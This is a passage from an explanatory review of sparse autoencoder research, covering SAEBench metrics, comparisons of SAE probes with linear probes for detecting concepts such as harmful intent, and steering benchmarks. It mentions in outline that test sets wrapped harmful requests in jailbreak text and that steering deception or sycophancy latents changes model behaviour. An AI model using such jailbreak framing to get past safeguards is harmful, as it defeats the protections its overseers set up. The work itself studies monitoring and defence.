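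Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, then concluded that they had been unfair to SAEs. They improved the training and, at each location in the model, chose the SAE whose edits came closest to the real target activation. With just one latent swapped for another, these SAEs almost matched the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs did better than ReLU SAEs, and TopK SAEs with *k* = 3 mostly did better still. Across SAEs, a low L0 predicted accurate edits better than a high reconstruction score did, although they measured accuracy only by distance from the target activation.

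The final version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), accordingly describes Gated and TopK SAEs as competitive with supervised dictionaries. But this success relied on knowing a lot about the task. The team trained the SAEs only on these sentences, used target activations to choose among the SAEs, and set *k* = 3 because there were three known attributes. ReLU SAEs trained on web text, which are closer to what people use in practice, still did badly. Edits also worked less well when the team picked latents by their apparent meaning, as someone steering a model by latents' labels would, than when it searched for the best latents for each edit.

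The first version also describes two failures that a reconstruction score would not reveal. In one, the answer name and the repeated name at an attention head affected the model's answer about equally, but the SAEs learned many latents for the answer name and few for the repeated one. The answer name's vectors were slightly longer, and when the team shortened them, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name. A small difference in vector length can therefore cause SAEs to underrepresent a feature that matters.

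The other failure involved word order, which has only two values. The SAEs often split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with points drawn from two round clusters. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents achieved a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster. The reader of the Conjecture report had wondered what an SAE would find in data made of a few clusters, and part of the answer is that it can find many meaningless directions.

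### How SAEBench scores an SAE

Tracing a task in this much detail takes too much work to repeat easily for hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight quicker metrics that together take an hour or two per SAE. They trained over 200 SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They covered seven training methods: ReLU, *p*-annealing, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

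One of the eight metrics is the familiar loss recovered, plotted against L0. The others need some explanation.

Sparse probing measures whether a known concept has its own latent. To test for French, for example, the benchmark averages each latent's output over a text and picks the latent whose average differs most between French texts and others. It then trains a logistic regression on that latent alone and reports the regression's accuracy on new texts. The benchmark has 35 such tasks, covering languages, professions, product reviews, programming languages and news topics. It can also use the best two or five latents.

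The absorption metric returns to the first-letter task. A linear probe gives the direction for "starts with S", and the benchmark measures how much of that direction each latent adds to the reconstruction of a word. The score is the share that comes from latents other than the main S latents:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{other latents}}{\text{other latents} + \text{main latents}}$$

The score for "short" is 1 if the main latents don't activate on it and the "short" latent supplies the S direction instead, and 0.75 if the main latents still supply a quarter of that direction. Unlike the original measure, this one counts such partial cases and works in late layers. But it no longer switches latents off, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the absorbed information.

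The automated interpretability score is a simpler version of the one that Cunningham and colleagues used. GPT-4o mini explains each latent, and a language model uses the explanation to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent, rather than predicting the latent's activation on every token. Ten of the texts are random, and four are chosen because they activate the latent. The score is the average accuracy over 1,000 latents. High scores are less impressive than they look because a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14 texts, or 71%, if the random texts don't activate the latent.

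Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether zeroing a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier. It automates a method called SHIFT, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which a person looks through the latents that a classifier relies on and removes the irrelevant ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, describe the procedure with biographies of professors and nurses:

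1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender as well as profession.
2. Train a second probe to detect gender, and score each latent by how much it contributes to that probe.
3. Set the outputs of the highest-scoring latents to zero, usually 20 of them in SAEBench.
4. Test the first classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

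The contribution of a latent in step 2 is

$$(d \cdot P)\,(\bar{f}_{\text{men}} - \bar{f}_{\text{women}})$$

where *d* is its decoder direction, *P* is the direction of the gender probe, and the bracket is the difference in its average output between men and women. A latent that fires equally for both therefore scores zero, whatever its direction. The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the zeroing achieves:

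$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, the ideal one is 95% accurate, and zeroing raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 81%, then SCR is 0.6.

Unlike SCR, which needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a set of classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The benchmark trains a probe for each class, then, for one class at a time, zeroes the latents that contribute most to that class's probe. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other four probes by 2 points on average, the score for dentists is the difference, 0.18. The TPP score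 is the average over all the classes. A low score can mean that the chosen latents miss much of the concept or that they also carry other concepts.

In their 2024 study, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues checked that SCR and TPP scores rose on average during training and that both metrics distinguished TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from ReLU SAEs. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet discard latents that didn't seem related to the right concept. Scores with and without this filtering correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench leaves the filtering out.

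RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact that the model uses without changing related facts. The benchmark encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. If the selected latents represent only the country, the model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others. The original benchmark, *RAVEL* (2024), compared five families of interpretability methods on Llama 2 7B, and the best was a supervised method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues used a version of that method as an upper reference point on Gemma 2 2B, where it scored 0.87. The SAEs also get some supervision, because 7,000 examples determine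 which latents to copy.

The unlearning metric measures whether an SAE can make a model forget dangerous biology while keeping other knowledge. The benchmark finds 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology text but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to a large negative value whenever they fire. It then tests the model on multiple-choice questions that the model could previously answer. The score is the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, above 99%.

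### Matryoshka SAEs against the trade-off curve

The SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B had a clear order on reconstruction when L0 was below 100. BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, *p*-annealing and ReLU. Although Matryoshka SAEs were fifth on reconstruction, they had the best scores on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

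Other pairs of methods also ranked differently on different tests. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than *p*-annealing SAEs but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs gave the worst reconstructions and also trailed on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so a poor trade-off curve can still indicate poor results on other tests. But at an L0 above 200, they scored highest on sparse probing with a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off curve is necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since the method with the fifth-best curve won most of the other tests.

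Width also had mixed effects. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most methods but generally rose for Matryoshka. This pattern largely persisted when the team zeroed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, so the fact that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide SAE probably doesn't fully explain the fall. ReLU SAEs were an exception, improving with width from a very low starting point. All the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones may also have needed more training. In Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability again improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

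As in the tests by Gao and colleagues, no single L0 was best on every metric. Lower values often helped interpretability, while RAVEL and TPP scores were highest above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise. They also chose not to combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes mainly from one layer of one model. Their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but the ranking may instead vary between models, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Chanin (2026) later found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SCR and TPP are unreliable at their standard settings, which weakens the evidence for two of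 the five wins. The absorption result is better supported, since Bussmann and colleagues had found the same large difference with the original measure.

### Which scores measure a use?

SAEBench mixes tasks that someone might want to do with scores that only stand in for them:

| Score | What counts as success | Use or proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well with reconstructions | Proxy |
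| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict when a latent fires | Proxy for human understanding |
| Absorption | The main latents carry the first-letter direction | Proxy, for one known failure |
| Sparse probing | One latent detects a known concept | Proxy, close to the use of detecting concepts |
| TPP | Zeroing latents damages only the intended probe | Proxy |
| SCR | Zeroing latents makes a biased classifier more accurate | Simplified use |
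| RAVEL | Copying latents changes one fact in the model's answers | Simplified use |
| Unlearning | The model loses hazardous knowledge and keeps the rest | Use |

Sparse probing is a proxy because someone who needs an accurate detector has no reason to limit it to one latent. It is less clear whether SCR is a proxy. The original SHIFT method could help someone who has only biased data, because a person can recognise gender latents without gender labels. SAEBench instead finds these latents with a probe trained on gender labels, and someone who has those labels could use existing methods to remove the concept. Both SCR and TPP test classifiers attached to the activations, so neither shows that zeroing the latents would change what the language model writes.

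The RAVEL and unlearning tests do change the model's answers, but both are narrow. RAVEL covers facts about cities and Nobel laureates. Only one of the existing unlearning tests was usable with Gemma 2 2B, because the model lacked enough of the knowledge needed for the others. On that test, Gemma Scope SAEs from the deepest layers tested scored near zero at every width.

Even on the practical tasks, these scores mainly compare one SAE with another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of the tasks, which they kept to cover a wide range of abilities. Someone who picks the best SAE on the benchmark would still need to check whether a simpler method does the job better.

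## Do SAE latents detect concepts better than linear probes?

A linear probe on the raw activations is the simplest way to detect a known concept. A probe on SAE latents needs the same labels plus a trained SAE. The SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't add information, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some.

A single latent is a kind of linear probe. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, it fires when the dot product of its encoder row with the activation passes a threshold. A linear probe works the same way, but training chooses its direction and threshold to fit the labels. So with unlimited labels, the best linear probe is at least as accurate as the best latent, as long as the new data resemble the training data.

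SAE latents could detect concepts better than linear probes when labels are limited. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 entries, so a linear probe trained on 1,024 examples can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if we assign the labels at random. Many directions therefore fit the examples, and the probe may choose one that relies on some accident of the dataset. If one SAE latent already represents the concept, we need only enough labels to identify that latent.

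This argument is about inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of the solutions that fit the data over others. The bias should help most when there are few examples or when one class is rare. It should also help when some labels are wrong, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the mistakes, while a single latent can't. A latent that represents the real concept should also keep working on new kinds of text, where patterns peculiar to the training set no longer hold.

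### Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2024) compared SAE latents with raw activations as inputs to classifiers that flag harmful prompts about biological weapons. The latents and activations came from the middle layer of each of two models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The team trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and one set of human data.

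The classifier needs a single vector for a prompt with many tokens. That vector can come from the last token alone or from max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest output anywhere in the prompt. Max-pooled latents beat raw activations on the synthetic test sets, though only slightly on the small model. On the human data, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The gap was wider on prompts that the team had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the latents had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

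This looked like the predicted advantage on unfamiliar data, but it came from one task and an SAE that the team had trained on extra biology text. The team also called raw activations a strong baseline. They suggested that both methods might improve if the classifier could learn how much weight to give each token, but they didn't test this.

In a side result, a classifier given only the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as those using latents or raw activations, which doesn't fit the idea that the latents isolate the concept. The team thought shrinkage might explain this, since shrinkage leaves a little of every active latent's direction in the error.

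### A larger test with 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison. It began with a two-week project by Kantamneni and Engels on over 60 datasets. In that project, SAE probes beat the best standard method 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. They also seemed to work well with bad labels. With 30% of the training labels wrong, they beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more noise, on over 60%. At that point, Kantamneni and Engels thought SAE probes were a useful addition to practitioners' existing methods.

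For the full paper, the team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the activation at the last token in layer 20, and encoded it with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Much as in SAEBench's sparse-probing test, they kept the *k* latents whose average outputs differed most between positive and negative examples, but they set *k* to 16 or 128. They then trained a logistic regression on those latents, with an L1 penalty to limit how many it used.

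The team compared these probes with five standard methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

With so many datasets and methods, SAE probes will win some comparisons by luck. The team therefore used a test they called the "quiver of arrows" to check whether adding SAE probes to the available methods produces better classifiers. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

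Adding SAE probes to the methods being compared can make the result worse. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone who picks the method with the higher validation score will choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test.

With up to 1,024 examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The team had expected little from SAEs here, because a linear probe has plenty of data. They then tried four harder settings:

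| Difficulty | What the team varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
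| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test examples | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

Validation scores predict test scores poorly when labels are wrong or data is shifted, so the team compared two fixed methods instead of using the validation data to choose a method.

The toolkit test is weakest with very few examples. Most methods then have perfect validation scores, and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so an SAE probe was selected almost automatically. Including several SAE probes also gives them more chances to score well on validation data by luck. But this doesn't explain the overall result, because SAE probes also did worse when the team compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

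The reversal on wrong labels is harder to explain. The two-week project also used logistic regression as the baseline, so a stronger baseline can't be the reason. The team later switched from an SAE with a million latents to one with 16,000, and from counting wins to averaging scores. Either change could have contributed. In the paper, the SAE probe still scored higher on many individual datasets, but it did worse as the noise increased.

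SAE probes similarly gave no gain on Llama 3.1 8B when data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The team didn't repeat the shifted-data test on that model.

One shifted task shows how a latent can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text, and the altered test examples were in French. One latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English test but 0.64 on the French one, so testing it only in English would have missed the failure. When the team tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one at all.

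The team also tested whether SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they had one language model describe the probe's eight latents and another rank them by relevance, then dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and lowered it on the third. The gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift, so the main problem seems to be that even the relevant latents don't generalize to the new data.

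The team compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma 2 2B, including most of those described earlier. Probes on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Much of the work on those designs had aimed to improve the trade-off curve, and those improvements hardly carried over to this task.

### Using the whole prompt

These probes used only the last token, while Anthropic's latents had done best with max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried max-pooled latents on a random sample of 60 datasets. SAE probes had beaten the last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and with max-pooling they won on 19.6%.

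But the SAE probe could now use the whole prompt while the baselines still saw one token. Max-pooling the raw activations, as Anthropic had done, doesn't make the comparison fair. A latent's highest output indicates the strongest sign of its concept anywhere in the text, whereas one entry of an activation mixes many features, so its highest value means little. The team instead built a baseline that learns how to combine tokens:

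$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*, and *v* and *q* are learned vectors. The vector *v* scores each token for the concept, and *q* determines how much weight that token gets. This is called an attention probe because attention heads weight tokens in a similar way. Adding attention probes to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

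The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, perhaps because the team left some of the 60 out of the count. If so, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets. Still, the drop shows that much of the apparent advantage came from comparing a probe that used the whole prompt with one that didn't. The same may be true of Anthropic's result, or its task may be one of the few that suit SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't have Anthropic's data.

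### Finding faults in a dataset

A person can read the latents in an SAE probe to see what the probe relies on, which is harder with a probe that has thousands of weights on raw activations. Anthropic's team noticed that one of their classifier's most important latents fired on instructions about academic formatting. The classifier treated this latent as a sign that a prompt was harmless, because harmless prompts in the synthetic training data often contained such instructions.

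Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. One latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

They also looked at CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists have labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where its activation didn't match the labels did look ungrammatical. The team asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label 25% of the time. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the language models may have been too strict, or the labels may be less accurate than people thought.

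All the classifiers had similar overall accuracy on the new labels. On the sentences where the new labels differed from the official ones, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. The inductive-bias argument predicts this, since a single latent can't adapt to mistakes in the training labels. But the comparison is selective, because a classifier that learned the official labels perfectly would get every one of these sentences wrong.

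Logistic regression could also find both faults. Most of the sentences labeled grammatical that it confidently classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical. To check the other dataset, the team ran its logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation.

SAEs were still more convenient, because public tools already had descriptions and examples for many latents. The descriptions aren't always reliable, though. One latent detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". SAEs might also reveal more in a dataset with several faults, since a linear probe combines them all into one direction while an SAE probe lists its latents separately.

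### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined one task in more depth in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would comply. They chose the task because people care about it and because they thought SAEs might do well on unfamiliar prompts.

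The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team surrounded some harmful requests with text meant to get past the model's safeguards. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The shifted test set used different sources, ways of getting past safeguards, and harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms for a request's key words. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850.

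A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. With roughly 5 to 20 latents, SAE probes did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on shifted ones, contrary to the inductive-bias argument.

The team suspected that their SAEs were at fault because they had trained them on the chat model's activations on ordinary documents instead of conversations. Training new SAEs on conversations and fine-tuning the old ones on conversations helped by similar amounts. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the task's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant further difference.

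Smith and colleagues offered four explanations for the remaining gap:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe.
- It may be a simple combination, but the latents may not match the concepts cleanly.
- The SAE may have no latents for some of the relevant directions.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real concept, so using only a few latents wouldn't favour the real one.

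Another of their experiments helps to separate these explanations. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction rather than on a few latents. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on raw activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on shifted ones, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. So the SAE discards something that matters for the shifted prompts, which supports the idea of missing directions. Accidental patterns seem a less likely cause, because the team had already removed the ones they found.

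The team had found some of these problems by reading latents. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. Fixing this helped the linear probe too, which slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. The team doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although the method Kantamneni and colleagues used might have revealed it.

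The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs, at least for now. They said their probing results alone wouldn't have justified this, but other groups had reported negative results on unlearning and steering, and the few clear successes were mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They planned to keep using SAEs as one tool among others, and recommended that SAE researchers spend less effort on the trade-off curve and more on understanding why SAEs fail.

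### Later replications and exceptions

Linear probes have continued to outperform SAE latents in several later tests. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained classifiers on TopK latents from Gemma 2 2B and on raw activations, using eight of SAEBench's text-classification datasets. The latents averaged 94.6% accuracy and the raw activations 95.6%. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the two tied at 92.2%. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces the gap on synthetic data, with an average F1 of 0.974 for linear probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE.

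Barin-Pacela and colleagues don't conclude that linear probes are the best we can do. With many features in superposition, a concept can correspond to a direction and still be impossible to read accurately with a linear probe. The pentagon from earlier shows why, even with only one feature on at a time. Feature 1 at strength 0.2 gives a reading of 0.20 along its own direction, but features 2 and 5 at full strength each give 0.31. No linear probe can detect feature 1 at every strength from 0.2 up without also responding to the other two. A sparse decoder can, because (0.20, 0) and (0.31, 0.95) lie on different spokes.

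One study compared them on synthetic data, holding back certain combinations of features until the test. When the true directions were given and a search found the best sparse code for each input, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%. With up to 500 features, classical dictionary learning, which had to learn the directions, reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe. Many of their directions were wrong, and replacing their encoder with the slower search for each input's code didn't fix that.

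In the language models, the classical method beat linear probes by an average of only 0.17 percentage points. The datasets in that comparison contained no new combinations of concepts, which is where the method should help most. The method also failed to find the right directions in larger synthetic problems.

Other studies have found SAE probes ahead, often in comparisons where the SAE probe used the whole text and the baseline didn't. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, added up each latent's output over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Probes on these on/off values beat a probe on raw activations for tasks such as detecting toxic text, but the raw probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant benefit from converting latents to on/off values.

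*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025, OpenAI) compared probes on GPT-4o's raw activations with probes on an SAE with about 500,000 latents. Probes on max-pooled latents beat probes on raw last-token activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. They did worse on film reviews when there were few examples, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and pooling adds noise. When the test data came from another language or format, the SAE probes generalised worse than the raw-activation probes in two of four cases.

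Tillman and Mossing tried another way of gathering information from the whole text, though they didn't test an attention probe. They added a question at the end, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the expanded prompt. This probe needed fewer labelled examples than the SAE probe and performed about as well when there were many. It takes more compute because the model has to process the added question, so they still recommended SAE probes when the extra compute matters.

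In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes a system it built to find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the team trained on synthetic messages, then tested on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, and also beat attention probes that the team had tuned extensively. Pooling can't explain this result, because the system classifies each token separately.

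Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger, the SAE was narrower relative to the model's activations, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. In a separate test on synthetic data, SAE probes won on Japanese and mixed text but not on English, so the language may matter. Goodfire had also trained the main SAE partly on unlabelled Japanese text, which may have supplied useful information missing from the labelled examples. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, but its comparison is stronger than most. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task still matched or beat the SAE probe, depending on the measure.

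Two other studies show signs of the expected inductive bias. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAEs on image models gave better classifiers for shifted data than the original activations did. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on one to ten real examples of spam, plus synthetic ones written by a language model. SAE probes kept improving as the number of examples grew to 10 or 20 times the starting number, while linear probes levelled off and some other probes got worse. SAE probes may therefore be less likely to overfit to the style of the synthetic text, though the study covered only one dataset of this kind.

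### Was the test fair to SAEs?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested every task at layer 20, which they chose because the baselines did best there. This may have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage. A model might represent a concept with a single feature in layer 12 but spread it over many features by layer 20. A linear probe could still combine those features, but an SAE probe limited to a few latents would do worse. A fairer version of the toolkit test would include both kinds of probe at several layers.

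The size of this effect is unclear. Gallifant and colleagues tried early, middle and late layers and found only slightly better results in the middle, but they averaged over tasks, which could hide larger differences for individual concepts. Tyagi and Heimersheim list their use of a single layer as a limitation. The objection is weaker for probes that use 128 latents, because they can combine many partly relevant latents. Those probes didn't beat the baselines either.

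Others object that SAEs were meant to find concepts that nobody has labelled, not for supervised detection. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent met the researchers' criteria for that task. The researchers say this is to be expected, because the probe can use the labels and all 256 dimensions, while each latent has to be meaningful by itself.

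This limits what the probing results can tell us about discovery. The results still count somewhat against SAEs, because researchers had reasons to expect SAE probes to do better with scarce labels or shifted data, and those predictions mostly failed. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. The synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that the advantage can be substantial when a label depends on one feature and the test data contain new combinations of features. But when a label depends on many features, even a perfect SAE could do worse than a linear probe.

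One objection is that SAEs may describe the model's own concepts, which need not match the human labels. Gemma might have one feature for the English phrase "living room" and another for the French one. A latent that responds only to the English phrase would then be correct, and the mismatch would lie in the task. Similarly, "harmful intent" may be a category that people find useful but the model never represents as a single concept.

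That could be true, but it is hard to test without a list of the model's features, and one could use it to excuse almost any failure. Smith and colleagues also point out that if harmful intent were only a vague human category, it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well. The probe found a single direction that worked on prompts from new sources, and no SAE latent worked as well, though this doesn't prove that the model uses that direction.

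## How do SAEs fare at steering, editing and finding unknown concepts?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Steering tests this more directly, because researchers change an activation while the model is running and look at what it writes next. To steer with a latent, they encode the activation *x*, replace the latent's output $f_j$ with a chosen value *α*, decode, and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. The other latents' contributions cancel out, which leaves

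$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction. Steering with a latent therefore just adds a multiple of one direction to the activation, usually at every token. If *α* is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model starts repeating itself.

Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Anthropic later turned this latent up to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers. Latents for deception, sycophancy and bias also changed the model's behavior in the expected ways. These results show that some latents affect the output, but not that SAEs are a good way to control it.

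Steering can also have side effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) amplified latents involved in refusing unsafe requests in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. The model better resisted attempts to get past its safeguards, including those spread over several messages, but its scores on general benchmarks could fall.

### AxBench

Anyone with labelled examples can get a steering direction without an SAE. The simplest way is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with this and other methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts for the Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

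In the steering test, the model gets an ordinary instruction, such as a request for places to visit, and has to follow it while working in the concept. GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an excellent answer that ignores the concept gets nothing, and neither does one that just repeats "bridge". The average scores on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were:

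| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions tell the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning learns how to edit activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning adds small matrices to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training learns one direction for the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtraction gives one direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
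| SAE | The latent with the concept's label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | The latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

SAEs did worse than every other method in the table, though difference-in-means was only slightly ahead at layer 31. Using labelled text to find the latent that best detects the concept made almost no difference.

Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Comparing an SAE with prompting is therefore a poor test of whether the SAE has found the right directions, but it is the right comparison for someone who only wants to control the output. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 allow a fairer test of the directions because each also steers with a single direction.

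AxBench also tests whether each method can distinguish synthetic texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on activations and asking a language model, did better than the SAE, which agrees with the probing results.

### Choosing better latents

The latent that best detects a concept may not be the best one for producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". When they turned it up moderately, the model wrote about a teacher, and when they turned it up further, it repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" but doesn't fire on it. When they turned that one up, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

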